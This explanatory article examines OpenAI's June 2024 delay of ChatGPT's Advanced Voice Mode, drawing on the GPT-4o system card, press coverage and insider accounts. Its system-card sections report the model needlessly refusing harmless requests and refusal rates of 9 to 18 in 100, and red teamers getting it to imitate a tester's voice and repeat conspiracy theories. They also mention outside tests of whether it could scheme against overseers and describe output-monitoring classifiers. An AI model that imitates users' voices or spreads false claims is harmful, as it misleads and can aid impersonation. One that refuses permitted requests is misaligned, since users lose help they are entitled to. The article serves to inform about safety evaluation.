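# OpenAI's June 2024 delay of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode

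## The May 2024 demonstration and the June announcement of a delay

OpenAI demonstrated Advanced Voice Mode, a new voice feature for its chatbot ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. On 25 June it announced that the feature would reach its first test users about a month late. It said it still had work to do on refusing certain content, the user experience and server capacity.

That list includes both safety and product readiness, meaning whether a feature works well enough, fast enough and for enough people that a company can sell it. It is hard to say how much of the month went to each, partly because the design that made the new voice fast also removed a convenient place to check its output before it was spoken.

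### From three models to one

OpenAI had already added voice to ChatGPT in September 2023, and it described the parts in its launch post, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Whisper, the company's speech recognition system, turned the user's words into text. A language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, took in that text and produced a text answer. A text-to-speech model then read the answer aloud in one of five voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors.

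The chain was slow, taking an average of 2.8 seconds to reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the post that announced the new model. GPT-4 also received only a transcript, without the speaker's tone, other voices or background noise. It could output only text, so it could not laugh, sing or sound worried.

GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") replaced the chain of models with a single neural network, which OpenAI had trained on text, images and audio together. It turns spoken input directly into spoken output, without separate models to transcribe speech and read replies aloud. Its replies took 320 milliseconds on average, about as long as people take to reply in conversation and roughly a seventeenth of the wait with GPT-4. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of frontiers research, said in an interview for Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions*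 (2024) that emotion also no longer got lost between models.

The new model handled interruptions better mostly because it was faster. Someone who interrupts a five-second pipeline waits another five seconds for the new answer, compared with a third of a second for the new model. The new model still worked in turns. When OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default in July 2026, it wrote in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that the older feature had to wait for the user to stop speaking and could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of a turn.

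The single network also made spoken answers harder to check. In the old chain, every answer existed as text before ChatGPT spoke it, so OpenAI could apply the checks it already used for typed answers. GPT-4o produces speech without that stage. OpenAI reported that August in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, that it transcribed both the user's speech and the model's and ran a classifier over the transcript. A classifier is a separate program that labels inputs or outputs, here so that the system can block forbidden ones. The check has to keep up with a conversation whose main attraction is a reply in a third of a second, while a pause matters much less in typed chat.

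### What OpenAI promised on 13 May

In the livestreamed demonstration, ChatGPT coached an employee through deep breaths and read a story in a dramatic voice, then in a robotic one, then in song. It also translated between English and Italian and helped with an equation it saw through a phone's camera (Axios, *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities*, 2024). The feature was visibly unfinished. In *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*, Metz and Ghaffary (2024) noted that the audio frequently cut out and that, after the algebra, the model made an unprompted and flirtatious-sounding remark about an outfit.

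At first, users could give GPT-4o text and images and get only text back. OpenAI said the voice would follow "in the coming weeks" as an alpha for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan. An alpha is an early release to a small group, meant to gather feedback before a wider release. OpenAI repeated the promise in a second post that day, *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, and presented live voice and live video there as capabilities of one new Voice Mode.

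Elsewhere in the main announcement, OpenAI suggested a longer timetable. It wrote that audio brought "a variety of novel risks" and that it would work over the "upcoming weeks and months" on the infrastructure, usability and safety required for release. The two timetables are compatible if the alpha was weeks away and the full release months away, but a hurried reader would have remembered the shorter one.

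By then OpenAI had also decided, as a safeguard, that at launch the model would speak only in a few preset voices, which the company had recorded with paid actors. The restriction therefore did not result from the June delay, although OpenAI may have worked on enforcing it during those weeks.

Many users thought they already had the new voice. Two days after the demonstration, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) explained the mistake in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*. People saw "4o" selected in the iPhone app, tapped the headphone icon, often for the first time, and assumed they were hearing the voice from the demonstration. They were hearing the old chain, with GPT-4o as the text model in the middle. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Does anyone have access to the new voice model yet?*, one puzzled user reported asking the voice whether it could laugh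 and getting a no. On 16 May OpenAI updated the app with a notice that a new Voice Mode was still to come. The confusion is a good reason to distrust casual reports from those weeks by people who believed they had tried the new voice.

A dispute over one of the preset voices began in the same month. On 11 September 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invited the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declined a week later. He approached her team again on 10 May 2024, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The demonstration three days later used "Sky", a voice that many listeners likened to Johansson's role as an AI companion in the film *Her*. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, and on 20 May Johansson said publicly that it had done so after her lawyers demanded an explanation, as Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut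 down "Her" voice* (2024) reported. Documents and interviews from a Washington Post report, published in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, indicate that OpenAI had hired another actress for Sky months before Altman first contacted Johansson. Sky had been one of several voices in the older voice feature since 2023, so its removal is a poor explanation for a month's delay to a new model.

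### The statement of 25 June

One sign of a delay appeared before OpenAI announced it. *Must do better* (2024), a Bangkok Post column printed on 5 June but evidently written in May, mentions in passing that OpenAI said it had postponed the improved voice "to make fixes". This is weak evidence, because the columnist gave no date or direct quotation for the statement and may have been paraphrasing the May announcement, in which OpenAI had said that work remained.

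OpenAI posted the formal statement on X, and heise online's *OpenAI* quoted the same wording from the company's Discord server. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* has the full text.

OpenAI began the June announcement by saying it "had planned" to start the alpha in late June with a small group of Plus subscribers. Its May posts had given no date beyond "the coming weeks", so OpenAI disclosed the late June target in the same sentence that showed it would not be met. Late June had already begun. The May posts had also described an alpha for Plus users without indicating that only a small group would be included.

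Next came the new date. OpenAI needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch", which put the alpha in late July.

OpenAI then said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", improving the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to "scale to millions" while keeping responses in real time. It had listed the same three areas of work, infrastructure, usability and safety, in its 13 May announcement. The June statement therefore appears to describe known work that had taken longer than planned. It doesn't mention a newly discovered danger, though its wording doesn't rule one out.

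After the alpha, OpenAI would "expand based on what we learn", and it planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the fall. OpenAI calls this practice of releasing to successively larger groups iterative deployment. It had made a similar case for gradual release in September 2023, but it then expected to bring the older voice feature to all Plus and Enterprise customers within two weeks. The fall target for the new feature covered only Plus subscribers. The May posts give no earlier date for that wider release, so it is unclear whether the fall target was itself a postponement.

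OpenAI removed video and screen sharing from the schedule, saying that it was working on them separately and would report on their timing later. It had presented voice and video as one package in May, but only voice now had a target month. Leaving video without a date was arguably a bigger retreat from the demonstration than the more widely noticed four-week delay to voice.

Finally, OpenAI said that "exact timelines" depended on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar". The plural "timelines" covers both the alpha and the fall release, so even the new dates were provisional.

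### Which reason fits which date

The statement holds two dates and three kinds of work, and the work does not bear equally on both.

Server capacity explains the fall date much better than it explains the missed alpha, because a company does not need room for millions of users to admit a small group. At the end of June, OpenAI accidentally gave a few users access, and one of them recorded the new voice telling a spooky story with thunder in the background. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024), posted on 28 June, describes the episode and notes that OpenAI had confirmed it. Evidently the system could serve at least a few outsiders that month. Capacity may still have contributed to the missed alpha, since replies have to arrive in real time for the first thousand users too, and engineers may prefer to settle the serving system before outsiders depend on it. But OpenAI spoke of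 capacity for millions, and a small alpha would never have come near that number.

Refusal affects both dates because even one tester can record and publish something the model should have declined to say. The safeguard therefore has to work from the first day and keep working as more people get access. OpenAI did not specify what it meant by "certain content". Refusal also affects product quality, since a system can wrongly decline requests that the rules allow, known as over-refusal, as well as fail to decline those they forbid. In the system card, OpenAI classed needless disconnections as "a product quality and usability issue". Part of a month spent on refusal could therefore have gone into making the feature less irritating.

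The user experience is also a reason to delay both, though a weaker one for the alpha. Companies run alphas to find flaws, so flaws are an odd reason to delay one unless they are bad enough to spoil the test. Audio that keeps cutting out, as it did on stage in May, might well be that bad.

A similar objection applies to refusal, up to a point. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Axios in May that the company had done "a ton of red teaming", or deliberately looking for harmful or unwanted behaviour before release, but still needed to widen access and "see what weird things people do with it". On that view, a small alpha is itself a safety test, and postponing it delays what OpenAI would learn from it. It would still be reasonable to fix the faults that testers had already found before widening access.

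Of the reasons OpenAI gave for missing the June date, refusal looks like the strongest, user experience a possible one and capacity a weak one. OpenAI introduced the work on refusal with "For example" and the other two jobs with "We're also working on". On a strict reading, only refusal was an example of why OpenAI needed the extra month, and the other two were things it also happened to be doing. VentureBeat read it roughly that way and reported refusal as the reason. On a looser reading, all three are examples. Either way, "For example" marks the list as incomplete, so this ranking may leave out other reasons.

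OpenAI never published the bar the voice feature had to meet before launch, so outsiders can't check it against a required refusal rate, a maximum response delay or a limit on dropped conversations. OpenAI did have one public threshold for releasing models. Its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for rating catastrophic risks, allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. GPT-4o had already met that standard, on a scorecard dated 8 May, five days before the demonstration. The framework's four categories at the time were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model could pass in all four and still say something obscene or drop a conversation. The voice feature was therefore failing a different standard in June, and only OpenAI could tell when the feature had met it.

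## What reporters, users and company insiders said about the delay

Reporters who covered the delay on 25 and 26 June had very little information beyond OpenAI's statement. VentureBeat (2024) reprinted it in full, and other outlets based their stories on the same few sentences. The many reports that safety was the cause therefore came from a single source.

### How three reasons became one

Bloomberg's story is the clearest example of a headline that emphasized safety more than the article did. The Star in Malaysia published it as *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues*. In the text, Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI wanted to be sure the feature could "safely and effectively process requests from millions of users", which is at least as much about capacity as about safety, and then gave all three of the company's reasons. BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian channel under the same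 brand, used the same headline, so Bloomberg probably wrote it. The South China Morning Post ran the identical text under a headline that recalled the film *Her* and didn't mention safety.

Bloomberg also trimmed the quotation, starting it just after the words "For example", so its readers couldn't tell that the list was incomplete.

The Decoder, a site that covers AI, wrote that OpenAI had delayed the rollout "for safety reasons" and was also improving the user experience and the infrastructure. VentureBeat also led with safety, specifically the model's ability to refuse certain content. TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024) mentioned refusals and the user experience but not infrastructure capacity.

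A few outlets went beyond OpenAI's statement. The Independent's *OpenAI delays release of new voice for ChatGPT amid fears* said the company was postponing the release for "more safety tests". OpenAI had mentioned improving the model and meeting a safety bar, but had not announced any tests. Dizon (2024) also added testing in the headline, *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT Voice and Emotion Features for Further Safety Testing*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o Advanced Voice features* (2024) inferred that "some safety issues cropped up during testing". That is a fair guess, since a company usually works on refusals because its model failed to refuse something, but developers also do this work before every release, whether or not a test has gone badly.

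Other outlets explained the delay without using the word "safety". OODA Loop blamed "lingering issues", in wording that appears to come from TechCrunch, and heise online referred to ongoing problems.

OpenAI was partly responsible for the focus on safety. Its statement listed the model's ability to refuse content first and ended the timetable with the "high safety and reliability bar", and reporters with room for only one reason tend to use the first. Safety was also a more flattering reason than a shortage of servers, and it was more newsworthy that month because critics inside and outside the company were already complaining about its practices.

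*OpenAI Fans Slam Delay of ChatGPT Voice Mode*, Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, makes a better argument for singling out refusal. Landymore called OpenAI's other reasons, improving the user experience and preparing for more users, "boilerplate", since any company can give them at any time. Refusal was specific and slightly embarrassing, and Landymore took it as a hint of trouble. (Landymore also wrote that OpenAI "snuck in" this reason, though OpenAI listed it first.) The argument makes it more likely that OpenAI had real work to do on refusal, but it doesn't show how much of the month that work took.

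Other stories then treated the shortened version as background fact. A few weeks later, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* described the voice feature as "now slated for fall due to ongoing safety tests", leaving out the July alpha and the other two reasons for the delay.

### The case for a premature demonstration

Angry subscribers said OpenAI had shown something it could not yet ship. One user on X called the delay the "biggest rug pull in history" and accused the company of taking money for a product it knew it didn't have. Tom's Guide reported that people on Reddit said they felt "played", and that some said they had cancelled ChatGPT Plus after subscribing only to get the new voice. Nobody published a count of cancellations.

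The subscribers had fair grounds for complaint. In its app notice of 16 May, which Willison recorded, OpenAI repeated the phrase "the coming weeks" and added, "We'll let you know when you have access." A paying customer could reasonably read that as a promise of access soon. Almost six weeks later, most subscribers learned they would have to wait until the fall.

Users on X compared the delay to that of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model, which the company had unveiled on 15 February and still had not released to the public in late June. They complained that safety was again the reason for a delay that never ended. Matt Wolfe, who makes videos about AI tools, also compared the two. OpenAI had demonstrated the voice feature within three months of unveiling Sora, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and TechRadar thought this timing gave "some credence" to the theory that the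 demonstration was premature.

The accusation that there was no product at all is much weaker. OpenAI had posted several videos of the feature working, which TechRadar took as a sign that it was "far from marketing vaporware", and the accidental release at the end of June gave a few users access to it.

Ryan Morrison, a technology journalist, guessed that OpenAI would hold the release until after the US election in November. This was plausible, since a lifelike synthetic voice would have been awkward to launch during a campaign. But OpenAI had not mentioned the election, and its timeframe of "the fall" included weeks before and after it.

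Several users told OpenAI that it should have delayed the demonstration instead, according to The Independent. This criticism is consistent with the company's explanation. Even the best version of the sceptics' case concerns why the demonstration came so early and leaves open what OpenAI still had to do afterwards. A demonstration can be premature because the audio cuts out, because there are too few servers, or because the model will say things it shouldn't.

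### The Johansson theory

Some coverage of the delay also mentioned Scarlett Johansson's complaint about the Sky voice. The Independent included the dispute in its subheadline, alongside safety fears.

The evidence that the dispute caused the delay is mostly timing. OpenAI paused Sky five weeks before it announced the delay. 9to5Google (2024) noted that OpenAI did not say in June whether Sky would return with the new feature, so the matter was still unsettled.

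But Altman said the company had paused Sky "in our products", Fortune (2024) reported, and OpenAI could also have launched the new feature without that voice. Landymore described the delay as "apparently unrelated" to the dispute, but gave no source for that either.

A milder version of the theory is that the row made OpenAI and its lawyers more nervous about any voice that resembled a real person, and that extra checks took time. This is more plausible, but none of the insiders whom the Washington Post and Fortune later quoted said it.

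### What "not ready" meant

The most direct inside account came three months later, in a Wall Street Journal article on the company's internal troubles. It was published on 27 September 2024, two days after Murati announced that she was leaving. According to Business Insider's summary, the Journal reported that Murati had repeatedly delayed the launch of products, including voice and search, because she thought they were not ready.

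The summary suggests that a named executive, Murati, held voice back, apparently against pressure to release it. It doesn't prove that safety was the reason, because a voice feature could be unready either because it drops calls or because users can talk it into obscenity. The mention of search doesn't settle the question, since a search tool may also need work on both accuracy and harmful results. The summary also doesn't tie Murati's decisions to 25 June. The word "repeatedly" suggests several postponements, some of which OpenAI may never have announced.

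People inside OpenAI seem to have used the idea of readiness just as loosely, to cover both safety and quality. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, described a similar quarrel over o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Some staff thought o1 performed too inconsistently and was not safe enough. Many of Murati's teams also felt that nobody had properly shaped it into a product. OpenAI told the reporters that only its "internal safety and readiness processes" determined its release dates.

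The same Fortune article comes closest to linking Murati's delays to safety. A source said that she had sometimes postponed models, over the objections of commercial teams, when safety staff asked for more time. However, the source was describing models before GPT-4o and did not mention the voice feature.

In the rest of the Journal's article, by contrast, employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024).

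### The rush in May

Most of the detailed reporting from inside OpenAI is about the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May, six weeks before the company announced the voice delay. It describes OpenAI as unwilling to postpone that launch.

The Washington Post broke the story in July, in an article that the Sun Journal republished. Three people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

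A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a milder account. This person said the week had been enough to finish the work, although the timing was "squeezed" and the team's verdict afterwards was "Let's not do it again." The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

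Fortune's sources said the testing took nine days and that some people worked more than 20 hours a day. The Post's figure was a week, but the difference may only reflect what each source counted. One source said safety teams begged Murati for more time and she replied that the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's conference on 14 May. The source also said a researcher later found that GPT-4o was more persuasive than the company's limit allowed. OpenAI attributed that finding to a flaw in the later tests.

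OpenAI disputed the overall account, telling Fortune that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", but she conceded that the launch had been stressful and promised more time for testing in future.

Held also said that OpenAI had withheld some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". Held did not name the features, but voice was very likely among them, since GPT-4o launched without its new voice. The statement puts on record that safety was one reason for keeping voice out of the May launch, although the company was defending itself against a charge of haste. It explains the original gap between the demonstration and the alpha, but not why that gap then grew by a month.

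The Decoder treated the delay as further evidence that OpenAI had rushed in May. This has some merit, because a company that hurries a demonstration is more likely to find unfinished work afterwards. But the testers in the Post's story were looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and no source in either article said that the rush had left the voice feature's refusals unfinished. OpenAI had also planned from the start to release voice later than text.

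The two episodes show that OpenAI did not consistently put caution first. In May it kept its launch date although safety staff had asked for more time, and in June it postponed. But a delay in May would have left that week's publicity to Google. By late June the demonstration had already attracted publicity, the older voice feature still worked, and OpenAI had never announced the late June target. That made it easier to delay, whether out of caution about voice or to wait for more servers, and the May reporting doesn't establish which.

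According to these accounts, Murati refused to give safety staff more time in May and, possibly within weeks of that, held back Advanced Voice Mode because it was not ready. This makes it hard to portray her as defending safety against the sales staff.

### What the lawsuits add

Later lawsuits have also discussed the May launch but added little about voice. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had moved up the GPT-4o deadline to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

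Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) also describes a single week of testing and repeats the quotation about the party. The plaintiff's lawyers allege that Altman "personally overruled his safety team", whereas Fortune's source said Murati turned down the request. Both accounts could be true if Altman set the date and Murati enforced it.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) made a broader claim the same month, alleging that Altman had "personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit". If so, he would have made the voice decision, either with Murati or instead of her. The allegation gives no reason for any particular delay.

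Murati has since testified in a recorded deposition, which lawyers played in May 2026 during Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. She said that Altman had undermined her as technology chief. She also said he had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The article does not name the model, and the questions it reports centred on the months before Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Neither it nor Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) mentions the voice feature. Murati is probably the person best placed to explain what "not ready" meant, but neither account reports that the lawyers asked her.

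## What OpenAI's safety tests of the voice feature found

The GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published on 8 August 2024 when the alpha was already running, is the most detailed public account of the work on Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI chose and scored the tests itself, so the card isn't an independent audit. But it is far more specific than the June statement and includes several unfavorable results.

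### Four rounds of outside testing

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

In the first phase, ten people tried early versions of the model, sending speech or text and getting a single reply. In the second, 30 people tested a version that had its first safeguards, accepted images and could hold a longer conversation. In the third, 65 people tested a version with better safeguards, which OpenAI then adjusted again based on their findings. Testers in these three phases used an internal tool. The fourth phase, again with 65 people, was the first time anyone outside the company tested Advanced Voice Mode as a customer would, talking in real time through the iPhone app to near-final versions of the model. Those testers could also send video, which OpenAI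 dropped from the schedule in June.

On 13 May OpenAI had put the number of outside experts at "70+" and said that extended access for red teamers was starting that day. If both figures count the same kind of tester, perhaps 30 people joined over the next six weeks. OpenAI didn't date the phases, but the increase suggests that much of the fourth phase came after the demonstration.

That phase probably produced the most useful evidence for a launch decision. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testing early versions helps a developer discover what a model can do without safeguards, but adding safeguards may make those findings obsolete. Later versions are closer to what customers will get.

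The timing makes the delay look fairly ordinary. The alpha was due in late June, around when outside testing of the voice feature ended. If OpenAI had kept to its date, it would have admitted subscribers within days of the last tests, leaving little time to fix any problems 65 testers had just found in the app. The testing may also have overrun and pushed the alpha back; OpenAI never said when it had meant to finish.

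Outside testers were finishing their work on the voice feature when OpenAI announced the delay, so the dates of the outside testing don't fit The Independent's headline about a delay for "more safety tests". But OpenAI may well have kept testing internally through July, and outsiders were still testing the version for software developers in August.

### The voice that copied a tester

The finding that got the most attention was that the model could unexpectedly imitate a user's voice. In a recording OpenAI published with the card, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice resembling the red teamer's. OpenAI described such cases as rare and unintentional. News coverage such as heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* pointed out that this should have been impossible, since the feature was supposed to speak only in its preset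 voices.

The fault comes from the model's ability to copy a voice from a short clip, which the feature needs. Before each conversation, OpenAI gives the model a sample of the chosen preset voice, and the model speaks in that voice. The user's speech is also part of the model's input, so the model can presumably copy the user's voice too.

OpenAI linked some of the cases to short, often inaudible messages, such as a cough or a message from someone using a hands-free phone while driving. Spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled.

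Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with the discovery and raise two concerns. A model that can copy voices could help with fraud or impersonation, and even if nobody meant harm, users would expect the assistant to keep its own voice.

The dates give no evidence that this incident caused the delay. OpenAI didn't say when the recording was made, and red teamers had been working since March. By 13 May, OpenAI had already announced that it would limit the feature to preset voices and said that it had built "new safety systems to provide guardrails on voice outputs".

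### How the safeguards worked

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained the model further after the main training run, using example conversations in which the ideal answer always used the preset voice. In the same stage, it taught the model to refuse certain requests, such as identifying a person from their voice or reproducing copyrighted material.

The other safeguards operated during the conversation. If the moderation classifier found a request for erotic or violent speech in the transcript of the user's words, the system blocked the answer. OpenAI restricted this material because it thought hearing it could be "more evocative or harmful" than reading it.

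A second classifier compared the model's voice with the chosen preset as the model generated the audio. If the voice didn't match, the system stopped the audio and ended the conversation. The moderation classifier also checked a transcript of the model's words and blocked the most serious kinds of forbidden content.

A transcript contains no melody, so OpenAI built separate filters to detect and block music. It also adapted some of its text filters for copyrighted material to spoken conversations. For copyright reasons, it instructed the model not to sing at all during the alpha. The first subscribers therefore did not get the singing that OpenAI had shown on stage in May, when the model sang part of a story.

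OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards against erotic and violent speech didn't cover sounds without words. It added that there was "some evidence" that the model refused requests for sound effects in general. However, the user who got access by accident at the end of June recorded a story with thunder in the background. OpenAI may have made the model stricter about sound effects in July, but a single recording is weak evidence of that.

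### What the scores measure

OpenAI published scores on two of the safeguards for an early version of GPT-4o and the released version. A score of 1.0 would mean correct behaviour every time.

| Desired behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identify the speaker of a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handle questions about personal traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

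The first two rows cover requests to identify a person from audio. The model should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago", because the words identify him, but it should decline to say who is speaking if a celebrity reads out a random sentence. The released version almost always declined when it should have, but failed on 17% of the requests it was supposed to answer.

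The third row combines two rules. The model should refuse to guess at traits that nobody could know from a voice alone, such as intelligence or religion. It may answer questions about traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent, as long as it hedges ("they sound like they have a British accent"). OpenAI published a single score for both rules, so the remaining 16 errors in 100 could be forbidden guesses, needless refusals or a mixture.

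The improvements in the table are real, but no part of them can be credited to the extra month, July, because OpenAI never dated the early version. It may come from March, in which case most of the gains could have come before the demonstration.

The classifier that checks the voice has no early score. In the English test, its recall was 1.0, meaning it caught every wrong voice that OpenAI counted as a "meaningful" deviation. Its precision was 0.96, meaning 96% of the conversations it flagged contained a wrong voice.

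We can't tell from OpenAI's test results how often ordinary users would lose a conversation for no reason. Suppose the test contained 96 conversations with a wrong voice and 96 without. The classifier would then have wrongly flagged 4 of the 96 normal conversations, or about 4 in 100. Real users rarely trigger the voice imitation, so nearly all of their conversations are normal. At the same error rate, about 4 in every 100 would end needlessly, and almost every disconnection would be a mistake. OpenAI didn't publish the actual mix, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

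In other languages the precision was 0.95, or one more false alarm in every 100. That difference is surprisingly small, given that OpenAI singled out non-English conversations as the ones where its moderation might refuse too much. Excessive refusals may have been more common in languages outside the sample, which covered only about 20 of the most widely spoken, or another part of the moderation may have caused them.

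### Two sets of results for forbidden content

In its June statement, OpenAI mentioned the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". The closest published test covers content that OpenAI already banned in text, such as instructions for crimes or self-harm. OpenAI published two different sets of results for this test.

| Where the scores appear | Safe answers, text | Safe answers, audio | Harmless requests not refused, text | Harmless requests not refused, audio |
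|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, and the appendix of every version | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Main text of the PDF and the preprint | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The web page is consistent, but the OpenAI PDF has the lower scores in its main text and the higher ones in its appendix. The preprint that OpenAI posted has the same mismatch. OpenAI did not explain it. The company may have corrected the web page and forgotten the other two, or the two sets of scores may come from different test questions.

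According to the higher scores, the voice feature gave almost no unsafe answers in the test. According to the lower ones, it gave about 7 in 100, slightly more than the text version. Neither set includes an early version of the feature, so there is no earlier result to compare with in the area closest to OpenAI's stated reason for the delay.

OpenAI also reported that the refusals it had trained into the model for text carried over well to speech. If that was true by June, the "certain content" that still needed work was probably specific to audio, such as music, erotic speech or guesses about the speaker, though this is only an inference.

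### Clean test speech and noisy users

OpenAI made most of the test questions by converting written questions from its existing tests into speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system. This let it reuse large collections of questions quickly. It usually scored only the words of the reply. OpenAI also tested whether the speaker's voice affected safety behaviour, using synthetic speech modelled on 27 human voice samples from many countries, all in English, and found no variation.

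Synthetic questions leave out much of what happens in a real call. OpenAI said its tests might miss intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Elsewhere in the card, it reported anecdotal evidence that poor audio, noise, echoes and interruptions made the safeguards less reliable. Because the scores come mostly from clean speech, a score like 0.98 is probably somewhat too high for a user in a noisy place, such as a train.

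OpenAI listed this among the problems for which its remedies were "nascent or still in development". Red teamers had also got the model to repeat false claims and conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotive voice would make such claims more convincing. OpenAI released the alpha without solving these problems, so its unpublished launch criteria can't have required it to.

The tests also left open whether users would come to rely on the model emotionally. Some early testers spoke to it as if they had formed a bond with it, and one told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods, which a month's delay was too short to show. It left the matter for further study, which researchers took up after the release.

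### The catastrophic-risk ratings

GPT-4o had already met the release standard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in May, so the framework was not a reason for a delay. OpenAI rated the model medium risk overall, the highest rating that allowed release, only because its written text had marginally crossed the threshold for persuasion. It rated the voice low risk for persuasion and the model low risk in the other three categories.

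To test how persuasive the voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race wasn't close. Participants listened to a recorded message or held a conversation, with either the model or a human speaking, and OpenAI measured how far their political preferences shifted. The model's recordings had 78% of the effect of the human ones, and its conversations had 65%. A week later, the measured effects were 0.8% for the model's conversations and −0.72% for its recordings, so very little of the shift had lasted.

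OpenAI ran the framework's other tests on text. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, also examined GPT-4o after its text-only launch, but they tested whether it could act autonomously or scheme against its overseers. Some staff later said the May tests for catastrophic risks were rushed, but slower tests of that kind would have revealed little about voice problems such as singing copyrighted songs or hanging up on people.

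### When a safeguard is also a fault

In a footnote on the voice classifier, OpenAI acknowledged that needless disconnections are a matter of product quality. In the PDF, OpenAI attached the same footnote to its general over-refusal score. The voice feature wrongly refused 9 of every 100 harmless requests in one published version of that score and 18 in the other.

A stricter voice classifier catches more imitations but also cuts off more innocent users, and relaxing it has the opposite effect. A better classifier would catch more imitations and cut off fewer innocent users, so any time engineers spent building one in July was both safety work and product work.

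Later outside tests found both kinds of error. They used the audio models OpenAI offered to developers, so their results don't describe the ChatGPT alpha directly. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an October 2024 version in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*. It refused nearly every question about a speaker's age or gender, but also some harmless tasks, such as counting the people in a recording. Two sets of questions asked whether two clips came from the same speaker. The model mostly refused one set and answered the other, which Lin and colleagues attributed to differences in wording. They also suspected that it declined some music tasks because they were too hard, rather than for safety reasons.

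In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer private facts about speakers from more than 22,000 clips of real speech. GPT-4o's audio model refused far more often than most others. It refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 65% of those about education and 26% of those about age. The age figure is much lower than Lin and colleagues' result, perhaps because the model version or wording differed.

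The voice model also refused 54% of the questions about accent, although OpenAI's rules in the system card called for hedged answers. The same rules required it to refuse to guess a speaker's social and economic status, but it answered about a third of the questions about education. OpenAI could truthfully describe fixing either problem as work on refusals, although fixing the accent answers would make the product more useful and fixing the education answers would make it safer.

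## How the feature was released from July 2024 onward

OpenAI met both dates it had set in June, starting the alpha in late July and giving all Plus subscribers access by late October. The released version had fewer capabilities than the one demonstrated in May, and OpenAI explained only some of the omissions.

### The rollout

In July, Altman said that the first users would get the new voice within a couple of weeks, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI to make GPT-4o Advanced Voice available*. The alpha started on 30 July, 35 days after OpenAI announced the delay and 11 weeks after the demonstration. OpenAI notified "a small group of ChatGPT Plus users" by email and in the app. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI didn't explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI never published the size of the group.

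| Step | Date | OpenAI's June timetable | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha for a few Plus subscribers | 30 July 2024 | Late July | Yes |
| All Plus subscribers | 24–25 September 2024 in most countries, 22 October in the EU | Fall | Yes |
| Version for developers | 1 October 2024 | Not mentioned | No promise |
| Video and screen sharing | From 12 December 2024, outside the EU | No date | No promise |
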